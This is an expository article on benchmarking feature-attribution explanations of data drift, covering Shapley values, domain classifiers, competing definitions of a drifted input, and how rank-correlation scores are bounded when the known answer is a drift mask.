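# Testing feature-attribution explanations of drift when the drifting inputs are known

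## Drift, attribution scores and why a known answer is needed

Drift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model learned from (the source data) and the distribution of the data it is later used on (the target data). Usually only some of the inputs have changed. Feature-attribution methods give each input a score that should show how far it is responsible for the drift. In real data, nobody knows which inputs are truly responsible, so researchers build datasets in which they choose the drifting inputs themselves and then check whether a method finds them.

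Suppose a lender uses a model to predict each applicant's chance of default from ten columns of data. The lender updates its software so that people can apply by phone. Afterwards, the share of applicants asking for a large loan rises from 30% to 60%, and the share applying in the evening rises from 20% to 50%. The distributions of the other eight columns stay the same. Predicted defaults have gone up, and someone has to find out which columns to look at.

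A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, that leaves the relation of label to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, unchanged. A concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, for example when applicants with the same ten values default more or less often than they used to. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give the older names, virtual drift and real drift respectively, and trace drift to changes in the observed process, in its surroundings or in the sensors. The two kinds often occur together. If an update switches the income column from yearly to monthly figures, the column's distribution changes. The relation of recorded income to default changes too, because a recorded 3,000 now belongs to a much richer borrower than before.

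### Attribution scores and the Shapley value

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature attribution method as a function that takes a model and a data point and returns one weight per input. These weights are the attribution scores. An explanation of drift must instead account for a difference between two sets of data, such as a rise in the average prediction.

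Many of these methods rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the result when only the inputs in $S$ take part. The share of input $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. The analyst chooses what "taking part" means. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, define $v(S)$ as the model's prediction if only the inputs in $S$ had shifted. To compute it, they match each new row with its most likely earlier version using optimal transport, which pairs two samples so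 that the total difference between paired rows is as small as possible. They then put the earlier values back into every column outside $S$.

Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, work through several cases small enough to check by hand. Let the model be $f(x, y) = xy$, with the inputs moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so that the output moves from 0 to 2. Whichever input moves first adds nothing, because the other is still 0, and the input that moves second adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1, and these shares sum to the total change of 2.

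If the model is $x - y$ and the inputs move as before, the output goes from 0 to −1, and the shares are 1 for $x$ and −2 for $y$. But if the analyst measures drift as an unsigned distance, the total is 1, and $x$ gets 0 and $y$ gets 1, even though $x$ moved by the same amount in both calculations. Shanbhag and colleagues regard both calculations as defensible.

### Three questions about one dataset

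People who ask which inputs are responsible for drift may want to know which inputs changed, which changes affected the model's predictions or accuracy, or which inputs now have a different relation to the label. These questions have different answers on the lender's data.

Let $A = 1$ for a large loan, $H = 1$ for an evening application and $J = 1$ for an applicant who has held the same job for more than two years. Suppose the lender's model predicts a chance of default of $0.10 + 0.10A - 0.05J$, so the other columns have no effect, and that this was exactly right before the update. Around the time of the update, a wave of layoffs begins and a long-held job no longer predicts a lower chance of default, so the true chance becomes $0.10 + 0.10A$. Throughout, 60% of applicants have a long-held job.

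| Column | Share of applicants, before and after | Contribution to the rise in the average prediction | Effect on true chance of default, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 30%, 60% | 3 points | +10 points, +10 points |
| Evening application | 20%, 50% | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Long-held job | 60%, 60% | 0 | −5 points, 0 |

The distributions of two inputs changed, loan size and hour. Only loan size affected the predictions, raising their average from 10% to 13%. The hour is not in the formula, so its Shapley value is zero. The job column kept the same distribution, but its relation to the label changed. The true default rate is now 16%, three points above the average prediction, and that whole gap comes from the job column. The table would therefore look different if the lender had asked about errors rather than predictions.

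Researchers have built separate methods for each question. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, study how the relation between the inputs and the label changes. They subtract the expected label under the source data from the expected label under the target data, at the same input values and on a scale suited to the model, then look for a small set of inputs that determines the difference. For the lender, the difference is $0.05J$, so the set contains only the job column. On hospital records, their method identified respiratory failure, whose association with COVID-19 hospitalisation weakened after the Omicron variant arrived.

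*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) includes a synthetic case in which two distributions change at once. One is the distribution of a single input given the label, and the other is the distribution of the label given a hidden group, which the model infers from two other inputs. Both changes are real, but most of the fall in accuracy should be attributed to the second, because the model relies much more on the correlation between the group and the label than on the single input.

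The distinction matters when choosing a repair. Decker and colleagues point out that retraining may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but does little against a defective sensor. They also warn against the common shortcut of raising the alarm whenever an input both drifts and ranks as important to the model, because the model can be robust to that particular shift.

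### The domain classifier

Finding out which inputs changed requires neither the lender's model nor any repayment records. The analyst can train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell source data from target data, and see which inputs it relies on. The idea of comparing two samples in this way goes back to Friedman in 2003, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, who set out the procedure:

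1. Pool the two samples and label each row by its origin, 0 for source and 1 for target.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Work out how probable such an accuracy would be if the two distributions were the same.

With samples of equal size and no drift, accuracy should be near 50%. On 1,000 test rows, accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a result above roughly 52.6% is evidence of drift at the usual 5% level. If loan size and hour are unrelated to each other within each period, the best possible classifier on the lender's data would reach 68%.

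To find which inputs changed, the analyst looks at which ones are important to the classifier, using for example the weights of a linear model or the importance scores of a set of decision trees. The reasoning is that an input helps to separate old rows from new only if its distribution differs, either alone (marginal drift) or given the other inputs (conditional drift). *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) generalises this approach by training a model to predict when a row was observed, so that almost any method for explaining a model can explain drift.

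Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, used the technique on online payments. Whenever a fraud model's scores shifted, their system trained 50 small decision trees to separate the latest transactions from the preceding ones, and listed the most important columns in a report. They first had to remove columns that rise or fall steadily with time, because such a column separates the two periods almost perfectly and leaves little importance for the others.

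On the lender's data, a linear (logistic) domain classifier would give weights of about 1.39 to the evening column and 1.25 to loan size. It would rank the evening column first, although that column plays no part in the lender's predictions.

Shanbhag and colleagues produced much the same effect on purpose. They built a salary model with five inputs, generated 2,000 records for each of three days, and introduced a bug on the second day by removing the capital letter from the town name "Springfield". The model then treated everyone as living in the other town, which lowered each affected person's predicted salary by 20,000. The tree-based domain classifier of Pinto and colleagues and a Shapley method applied to the predictions both pointed to the location column. Shanbhag and colleagues then made years of experience drift as well, although each year adds only 100 to the salary. The domain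 classifier now ranked experience first, while the Shapley method still ranked location first. Shanbhag and colleagues count the classifier's ranking as an error, which it is if the aim is to explain the salaries. But experience had also drifted, so an answer that includes it is correct for someone asking which inputs changed.

### How researchers came to build the answer key

The explanations in the salary case can be judged only because its designers knew what they had altered. Pinto and colleagues had real transactions, for which collecting drift labels is, in their words, "an extremely difficult task", so they asked data scientists to rate 100 reports instead, 52 from alarms and 48 from quiet periods. The raters were more confident that the alarms were genuine, but over all the data they did not see significantly clearer patterns in the alarm reports. The exercise could not establish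 whether the columns at the top of a report were the right ones.

Researchers had already met this difficulty when explaining ordinary predictions. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, trace the use of synthetic data for such purposes to a benchmark that Guyon designed in 2003 for variable-selection methods. In 2019 Yang and Kim composed images from known foregrounds and backgrounds to control how much each should matter. Barr and colleagues applied the idea to tables, with informative columns that determine the label, redundant columns that are mixtures of the informative ones, and nuisance columns of pure noise. Adding redundant and nuisance columns changed the scores of the informative ones under SHAP, a popular method for approximating Shapley values, although the rule behind the labels had not changed. Liu and colleagues followed with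 XAI-Bench, a suite whose inputs come from distributions with known formulas, which lets researchers compute the true Shapley values. On real data, that would mean estimating a conditional distribution for every subset of the inputs.

However, planting a feature does not guarantee that a model uses it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier set of dog and bird pictures in which the background matched the label perfectly. The answer key for that set therefore put all the importance on the background, which was wrong because a model could classify the pictures well from the animals alone.

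To fix this, they weaken the original signal before adding a new one. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so no model can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$ from the original image alone. Then they add a manipulation, such as a watermark on every image of the positive class. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the bound must be using the watermark. At $r = 0.5$, the original image carries no information about the label, so nearly all of the attribution should fall in the watermarked region. At $r = 0.8$, the Shapley value gives a minimum share for the watermark. A perfect model has an accuracy of 1 with the watermark, at most 0.8 with only the rest of the image, and 0.5 with neither, so the watermark accounts for at least $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)] = 0.35$ of the 0.5 gain in accuracy, or 70%.

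Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image models at $r = 0.5$, with five kinds of manipulation, and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods they tried. On average it placed 69% of its attribution in the correct region, which covered 40% of the image, so it did better than chance but fell well short of what the experiment's design requires.

These keys record which inputs a model uses, and a test of drift needs a key to what changed. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) had by then built one, from randomly constructed Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variable depends on which) with time added as one of the variables. Later tests differ a great deal in their data and in their definition of a drifted input, but they share a recipe:

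1. Choose the drifted inputs, under a stated definition, and write them down as a drift mask (a one for each drifted input and a zero for each of the others) or as a graded amount of drift.
2. Generate source data and target data that differ only in the chosen way.
3. Run the attribution method on the two and collect its scores.
4. Compare the scores with the known answer, by rank correlation or by measures such as AUC, sensitivity and specificity.

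For the lender, a mask of the inputs that changed has ones for loan size and hour. The domain classifier ranks those two highest and gets a perfect score, while Shapley values of the average prediction identify only one of them. If the mask instead marks the inputs that moved the predictions, the Shapley values are right and the classifier ranks the wrong column first. If it marks the inputs whose relation to the label changed, both methods miss the job column because neither uses the repayment records.

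## What it means for one input to have drifted

The lender's loan-size and hour columns were unrelated, so it was clear which inputs had changed. In most real tables the columns are correlated, and a change in one column also alters how the others relate to it. Researchers have several definitions of a drifted input for such tables, which can produce different drift masks on the same data.

*Analysis of Drifting Features* uses the example of a closed cylinder of gas, where one instrument records the temperature and another the pressure. Let $x_1$ be the recorded temperature and $x_2$ the recorded pressure. In the source data both are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose one of three things happens before the target data arrive:

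- Case A: the thermometer develops a fault and reads 1 too high. The pressure readings stay as they were.
- Case B: someone heats the cylinder. The mean temperature rises by 1 and the pressure follows, rising by 0.8.
- Case C: a logging error fills the temperature column with genuine readings in random order. Each column keeps its distribution, but the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.

### Marginal and conditional drift

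Write $p$ for the source distribution and $q$ for the target distribution. Input $j$ has drifted marginally if

$$q(x_j) \neq p(x_j),$$

which means that a histogram of that column alone looks different. In Case A only the temperature drifts marginally, in Case B both inputs do, and in Case C neither does.

Input $j$ has drifted conditionally if, for some values of all the other inputs $x_{-j}$,

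$$q(x_j \mid x_{-j}) \neq p(x_j \mid x_{-j}).$$

An input has drifted if someone who knows every other reading in the row should now make a different prediction for it. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) bases its tests on this definition because an intruder can easily imitate one sensor's histogram by replaying old data.

In the source data, the expected temperature at a pressure of $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$, with a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and the same relationship holds for pressure given temperature. In Case A, the expected temperature at a given pressure becomes $0.8x_2 + 1$, and the expected pressure at a given temperature becomes $0.8(x_1 - 1) = 0.8x_1 - 0.8$. Both conditional distributions have changed, although nothing has happened to the pressure gauge. Its readings are now lower, on average, than the source relationship predicts from the recorded temperatures.

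In Case B, the expected pressure at a given temperature is $0.8 + 0.8(x_1 - 1) = 0.8x_1$, as before. The expected temperature at a given pressure is $1 + 0.8(x_2 - 0.8) = 0.8x_2 + 0.36$, which is higher than before. So only the temperature has drifted conditionally, although the distributions of both columns have changed.

A domain classifier, trained to tell source rows from target rows, follows the conditional definition. The best possible classifier compares the two densities at each row. If both distributions are normal with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the mean moves from 0 to $\delta$, the logarithm of the density ratio is

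$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta.$$

This is linear in $x$, so the weights of the best linear separator are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the inverse covariance matrix times the shift in the means. For the cylinder,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_A = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_B = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

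Each weight is the shift in the input's conditional mean divided by its conditional variance. The weights are 1/0.36 and −0.8/0.36 in Case A, and 0.36/0.36 and 0 in Case B. Anyone who measured drift by the size of the weights would conclude that the pressure in Case A had changed almost as much as the temperature.

In Case A, the pressure helps the classifier because it indicates what the temperature should have been. With equal numbers of old and new rows, the best possible accuracy is 69% using the temperature alone and 80% using both inputs. In Case B, it is 69% with or without the pressure.

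Conditional drift can also miss inputs that have clearly changed. If a table records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each column determines the other exactly, both before and after the cylinder heats up. Neither column drifts conditionally, however much the temperature changes.

### Inputs that induce drift and inputs that follow

Most people would say of Case B that the temperature changed and the pressure followed. *Analysis of Drifting Features* turns this into a definition by considering sets of inputs. A set $S$ is drift-inducing if the inputs outside it, $x_{S^c}$, do not drift once $x_S$ is known:

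$$q(x_{S^c} \mid x_S) = p(x_{S^c} \mid x_S).$$

The set of all inputs always qualifies, so the sets of interest are the minimal ones, which lose the property if any input is removed. An input is drift-inducing if it belongs to a minimal set. It is faithfully drifting if it drifts, alone or given some of the other inputs, but belongs to no minimal set.

In Case B the temperature forms a minimal set by itself, so it is drift-inducing and the pressure is faithfully drifting. In Case A neither input is enough alone, and both are drift-inducing. The minimal set is unique if every combination of values has a positive probability density. The Celsius and Fahrenheit columns violate that condition, and either could explain the other.

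Under the same condition, the two kinds of input correspond to an older distinction in feature selection. A drift-inducing input is strongly relevant to the time of observation, meaning that it helps to predict when a row was recorded even if all the other inputs are known. A faithfully drifting input is weakly relevant, and helps only if some of the others are missing. The drift-inducing inputs are then exactly those that drift conditionally. *On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) restates the distinction using mutual information, $I(T; X_F)$, which measures how much information the inputs in a set $F$ give about the time $T$. Once the drift-inducing inputs are in the set, adding faithfully drifting ones does not increase the mutual information.

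In the random networks that Hinder and colleagues used for testing, each input is a weighted sum of earlier inputs plus noise, and the drift adds an offset to a few chosen inputs. The drift-inducing inputs are those that receive an offset and their parents, the inputs that feed directly into them. The term therefore covers more than the causes of the drift, since a parent can get a one in the mask without receiving an offset.

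Hinder and colleagues scored each method on the same data against three answers to which inputs had drifted: the drift-inducing inputs, the inputs with an offset, and all the inputs connected to the drift by some path. The score was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen drifted input above a randomly chosen undrifted one. The table gives the average AUC for two importance measures in the networks with the most links and five offsets. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a column worsens a model's predictions. Boruta compares each column's importance in a set of decision trees with that of shuffled copies.

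| Known answer | Boruta | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-inducing inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Inputs with an offset | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| All connected inputs | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Boruta is better at finding the inputs with an offset, and permutation importance is better at finding everything connected to them. A benchmark that counted only one of these sets as correct would have missed the other result.

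### Change of a causal mechanism

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The causal mechanism of $x_j$ is its distribution given its parents in the graph, $PA_j$. An input has drifted in this sense if

$$q(x_j \mid PA_j) \neq p(x_j \mid PA_j).$$

An input's mechanism has changed if the input now responds differently to its direct causes or, when it has none in the graph, if its own distribution has changed. Under all three definitions, an input has drifted if it still depends on the time of observation after the analyst accounts for certain other inputs. The analyst accounts for no other inputs under marginal drift, all of them under conditional drift, and only the direct causes under mechanism change.

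Budhathoki and colleagues also measure how much each mechanism contributed. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, so the total change is a sum:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j D\bigl(q(x_j \mid PA_j) \,\|\, p(x_j \mid PA_j)\bigr).$$

Each term is an average over the parents' values in the target data. Suppose the analyst draws an arrow from temperature to pressure. In Case B, the total is 0.5, all from the temperature, which is consistent with the cylinder having been heated. In Case A, the total is 1.39, with 0.5 from the temperature and 0.89 from the pressure, so the larger share goes to the pressure gauge, even though it works.

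The mistake comes from the graph. Pressure depends on the true temperature of the gas, not the reading of a faulty thermometer, and the true temperature is not in the table. If the graph had an arrow from pressure to recorded temperature, the whole 1.39 would be attributed to the temperature. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that observational data may not identify the right graph, and leave the effects of using a wrong graph to further research.

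To explain a change in a single variable, such as its mean, the method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and averages each mechanism's effect over all possible orders, which gives Shapley values. In Case A, with the arrow from temperature to pressure, the temperature contributes +0.8 to the change in mean pressure and the pressure's own mechanism contributes −0.8, so both contributions are large although the mean pressure has not changed.

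They tested the method on a target that is the sum of one to four independent inputs and some noise. They added a constant to the mean of a random selection of these variables, so each variable's true contribution was the constant added to it. With constants between 1 and 5, the correct graph, 500 rows per sample and linear regression, the absolute errors summed over all the variables averaged 0.29. Boosted decision trees, a more flexible model, did much worse, and were still less accurate at 4,000 rows. The method therefore needs good estimates of every mechanism as well as a correct graph. Sampling noise alone gives an unchanged mechanism a small contribution, so they recommend first testing whether each mechanism changed, and setting its contribution to zero if the test finds no change.

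When applied to US census records, the method attributed almost all of the difference in mean income between men and women to the distribution of occupation given education. The correct attribution for these data is not known, so Budhathoki and colleagues could only argue that the result was plausible.

### Working out what would reverse the drift

*Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of drift by what someone could do about the drift. The paper adds time to the causal graph as a variable that no other variable affects. If there is drift, arrows lead from time to the inputs whose mechanisms changed, called the children of time. A set of inputs is drift-reversing if controlling those inputs alone would reproduce the data of an earlier period.

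They illustrate this with a sprinkler that runs on a timer and also switches itself off when it rains. The street is dry in the evening because the timer has turned the sprinkler off. Turning it on in all weathers would introduce a new drift, because it would change how the sprinkler depends on rain. The operator must either control the weather as well or run the sprinkler only when it isn't raining. In general, the children of time together with all their ancestors in the graph form a drift-reversing set. Changing the children alone is enough if the operator may take their other parents into account.

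This also explains why an untouched input can count as drift-inducing. In Case A, restoring the old temperature readings requires knowing the pressure, because the restored readings must have the right correlation with it. The drift-inducing inputs are the children of time and those children's other parents, so they include the untouched inputs needed to restore the changed ones.

Komnick and colleagues tested the approach on semi-synthetic data, sampled from networks fitted to census records and to records of Portuguese school pupils. They altered chosen distributions partway through each stream of data and ran the PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from tests of independence. When they made women more likely to work in science and technology, the algorithm found an arrow from time to occupation in nine of ten runs. When they simulated enrolling girls in a support programme, it identified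 school support as the only child of time in all ten runs. On the unaltered pupil data, however, it had recovered only 8 of the 26 true arrows with the right direction, so finding the inputs next to time seems much easier than finding the whole graph. The full list of ancestors is less trustworthy because it depends on the direction of many other arrows. The evidence is also limited to four scenarios, each with one abrupt change.

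### When only the correlation changes

In Case C both means stay at 0, so $\delta = 0$ and the best linear separator gives both inputs a weight of 0. A more flexible classifier can detect the drift, because the logarithm of the density ratio is now

$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \approx 0.89\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 2.22\,x_1 x_2 - 0.51.$$

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves this formula unchanged, so an attribution method that treats all columns alike has no basis for ranking one above the other. If the logging error had scrambled the pressure column instead, the joint distribution would have been the same. An experimenter who scrambles the temperature and writes the mask (1, 0) therefore expects the method to recover information that the two samples do not contain.

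*Analysis of Drifting Features* gives a similar example, in which two clusters at opposite corners of a square move to the other two corners, and counts both inputs as drifting. A causal graph attributes the drift to one input, but which one depends on the direction of the arrow. If temperature affects pressure, the mechanism of pressure has changed, and if pressure affects temperature, the mechanism of temperature has changed.

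*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) offers another way to choose. If the shift is so strong that the altered columns of the two samples no longer overlap, the manipulated inputs are the smallest set whose removal leaves the distribution of the remaining inputs unchanged. For the cylinder, this rule selects the temperature in Case A, because the pressure readings alone show no drift. In Case C, removing either column is enough.

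| Definition of a drifted input | A: faulty thermometer | B: heated cylinder | C: scrambled column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal drift | temperature | both | neither |
| Conditional drift (drift-inducing) | both | temperature | both |
| Changed mechanism, temperature → pressure | both | temperature | pressure |
| Changed mechanism, pressure → temperature | temperature | both | temperature |
| Changed mechanism, true temperature → both readings | temperature | neither | temperature |
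| Smallest set to remove | temperature | both | either one |

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

An engineer repairing a sensor wants the answer in the row with the true temperature, but cannot compute it because nobody has measured that temperature. Marginal drift is a poor substitute because it would flag two working instruments in Case B and no instruments in Case C.

Conditional drift is better at revealing that two instruments no longer agree, but it does not show which one is wrong. Comparing it with marginal drift helps. In Case B the pressure moved and kept its old relation to the temperature, as expected after a real change in the gas. In Case A the pressure did not move but lost that relation, which suggests that the thermometer is at fault. If the engineer already knows that a few sensors are faulty and the rest are sound, the most useful definition is the smallest set of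 inputs to remove. A third correlated instrument would resolve Case C, because removing the scrambled column would then be the only way to leave a pair whose relation had not changed.

Someone looking for the cause of a change needs the mechanism definition, which in Case B identifies the temperature and excludes the pressure, which changed only in response. This definition requires a causal graph that includes the important common causes. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give a medical example in which severely ill patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the association between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as before. An analyst without data on severity would probably conclude that the treatment had become more or less effective.

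None of these definitions is enough to decide whether to retrain a model, because they describe the inputs and leave out the label. Even the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is an imperfect guide. In their survey of concept drift, Hinder and colleagues cite proofs that a pure covariate shift can change which model is best, and that a concept shift can leave both the best model and its error unchanged. The first can happen when a straight line is fitted to a curve, since the best line depends on where the data lie. As an example of the second, suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have default rates of 60% and 70%, and the rates swap. The best yes-or-no prediction is still "default" for everyone, and it is still wrong 35% of the time.

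The mechanism definition can still help in choosing a repair. Barboza and colleagues simulated data streams from three causal graphs and fed them to a decision tree that learns row by row. Changing inputs that have no parents clearly lowered accuracy on only one of the graphs. Changing how later inputs respond to their parents usually caused a drop, followed by a recovery as the tree learned from new rows. Discarding the old tree after an alarm had mixed results. Barboza and colleagues suspect that starting afresh is necessary when the new data contradict what the model learned. When the data have only moved into an unfamiliar region, they think the model needs more examples from that region but can keep what it has learned.

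## Rank correlation between attribution scores and the true drift

After choosing a definition of drift and generating the data, an experimenter can compare the known answer with the method's attribution scores. Scores from different methods have no common unit. A domain classifier's weights for the lender's columns are changes in log-odds, while Shapley values of the average prediction are in percentage points. Rank correlation avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the inputs. It is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when one is random. If the known answer is a drift mask, however, even a perfect ranking usually scores well below 1, so raw values are easy to misread.

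### What the scores are compared with

The known answer, or target, can be a mask of which inputs drifted, the amount each one drifted, or the harm each drift did. The lender's mask has ones only for loan size and the evening column. A target based on amount depends on how drift is measured. The two columns drifted equally in percentage points, but the evening column drifted further in log-odds. If harm means the change in the average prediction, loan size caused all of it.

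Harm can also be measured by how soon a model fails. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a test on a classifier that predicts treatment. The experimenters took its five most important features by SHAP value, gradually weakened the causal link between each one and the outcome, and recorded when the classifier broke down. It broke down for only one feature, even though the other four were put through the largest change in the simulation. Ranking the features by how soon the model fails therefore puts one at the top and leaves the other four tied below it.

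An input's importance for predicting the label differs from all of these targets. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark that removes columns from the test data and measures the loss of performance, ranks columns by Pearson correlation as a proxy for their importance to the task. On the lender's data, such a ranking would place the long-held job above the evening column, because only the job was related to default before the update, even though the evening column was the one whose distribution changed.

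Researchers also measure the stability of explanations by computing rank correlations between two periods. In *CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.996, although one column, the use of revolving credit, had a population stability index of 0.33. This index measures how far a histogram has moved. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring time windows under drift. These correlations show that the models went on relying on much the same inputs, but they are not evidence that the rankings identify the inputs that drifted.

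The ranking can also be of shifts instead of inputs. *TRACE* (2026) ranks shifts of increasing severity and reports a Spearman correlation above 0.98 on one synthetic dataset and above 0.75 on another. The result shows that a diagnostic score rises with the true change in a model's expected error, but it doesn't show whether the score can identify the responsible input.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b

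Suppose a method ranks the lender's evening column first, loan size fourth, and undrifted columns second and third. All ten scores are different.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists of ranks. The lowest value gets rank 1, and tied values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In the mask, the eight zeros occupy ranks 1 to 8, so each gets 4.5, and the two ones occupy ranks 9 and 10, so each gets 9.5. In the method's scores, the evening column has rank 10 and loan size has rank 7. The correlation between the two lists of ranks is 0.52.

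Textbooks often give a shortcut,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$ and $d$ is the number of inputs. It is only correct when neither list has ties. Here it would give 0.62.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of inputs instead. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same input higher and discordant if they disagree. Tau-b, the default version in SciPy, a widely used Python library, corrects for ties:

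$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}.$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $T$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first list, and $U$ is the number tied only in the second. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, but the mask ties 29 of them. The other 16 pairs each contain one drifted and one undrifted input. The method orders 14 of these correctly and 2 incorrectly, so $\tau_b = (14-2)/\sqrt{16 \times 45} = 0.45$.

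The AUC is the share of these same 16 pairs that the method orders correctly, 14/16 or 0.875. The three measures use the same information about this ranking and differ only in scale.

### The highest rho that a mask allows

A perfect ranking, with the two drifted columns first and second, has a rho of 0.70 because the mask ties the eight undrifted columns. The method gives each of those columns a different score, so no ordering can match the ties.

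The general formula takes a few steps. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that drifted, so that $m = pd$ inputs have a one in the mask. An input's rank is one more than the number of inputs below it. On average, a drifted input has $\text{AUC}\,(d-m)$ undrifted inputs and $(m-1)/2$ other drifted inputs below it, which makes the mean rank of the drifted inputs

$$\bar R_1 = \text{AUC}\,(d-m) + \frac{m+1}{2}.$$

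By the same reasoning, the mean rank of the undrifted inputs is

$$\bar R_0 = (1-\text{AUC})\,m + \frac{d-m+1}{2}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\bar R_1 - \bar R_0 = \frac{d}{2}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1).$$

The correlation between a list of zeros and ones and any other list is the difference between the two group means, times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, divided by the standard deviation of the other list. Replacing the zeros and ones with 4.5 and 9.5 only changes the scale, so it does not affect the correlation. The ranks 1 to $d$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(d^2-1)/12}$. Therefore

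$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUC} - 1) \times \frac{\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\;d}{\sqrt{d^2-1}}.$$

The first factor runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on how well the method separates drifted from undrifted inputs. The second factor is the ceiling, which is the value of rho for a perfect ranking. The designer of the test sets it by choosing $d$ and $p$. In the example, the first factor is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.70, so rho is 0.52. Tau-b is also $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$ times a ceiling, which is 0.60 in the example.

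With ten inputs, the ceiling for rho is 0.52 if one input drifted and 0.87 if five did. With one drifted input among a hundred, it is only 0.17. Raw values from tests with different shares of drifted inputs are therefore not comparable. Three rankings of ten inputs happen to have exactly the same rho:

| Drifted inputs | Their places in the ranking | AUC | Rho | Ceiling | Rho divided by ceiling |
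|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1st and 4th | 0.875 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1st to 4th, and 10th | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The ranking in the first row is perfect, while the one in the last row puts a drifted input at the bottom. Dividing the rank correlation by its ceiling gives $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$, the rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking in any of the tests.

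Averaging raw rho values can also put two methods in the wrong order. Suppose a benchmark has two tests, one with a single drifted input and one with five, and method A produces the rankings in the first and last rows of the table. Method B ranks the single drifted input third in the first test and ranks all five drifted inputs above the rest in the second. B has the higher average rho, 0.58 against 0.52, because the test with five drifted inputs has a higher ceiling and therefore more weight in the average. Dividing each rho by its ceiling before averaging puts A slightly ahead, with 0.80 against 0.78.

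A graded target may barely raise the ceiling. If the lender's target gives the evening column a slightly larger amount than loan size and every other input zero, those eight inputs are still tied and the ceiling is still 0.70. The ceiling reaches 1 only if every input has drifted by a different amount.

### What a random ranking scores

If a method orders the $d$ inputs at random, rho averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, whatever the share of drifted inputs. With ten inputs the standard deviation is 0.33, so the example's rho of 0.52 is about 1.6 standard deviations above the chance average.

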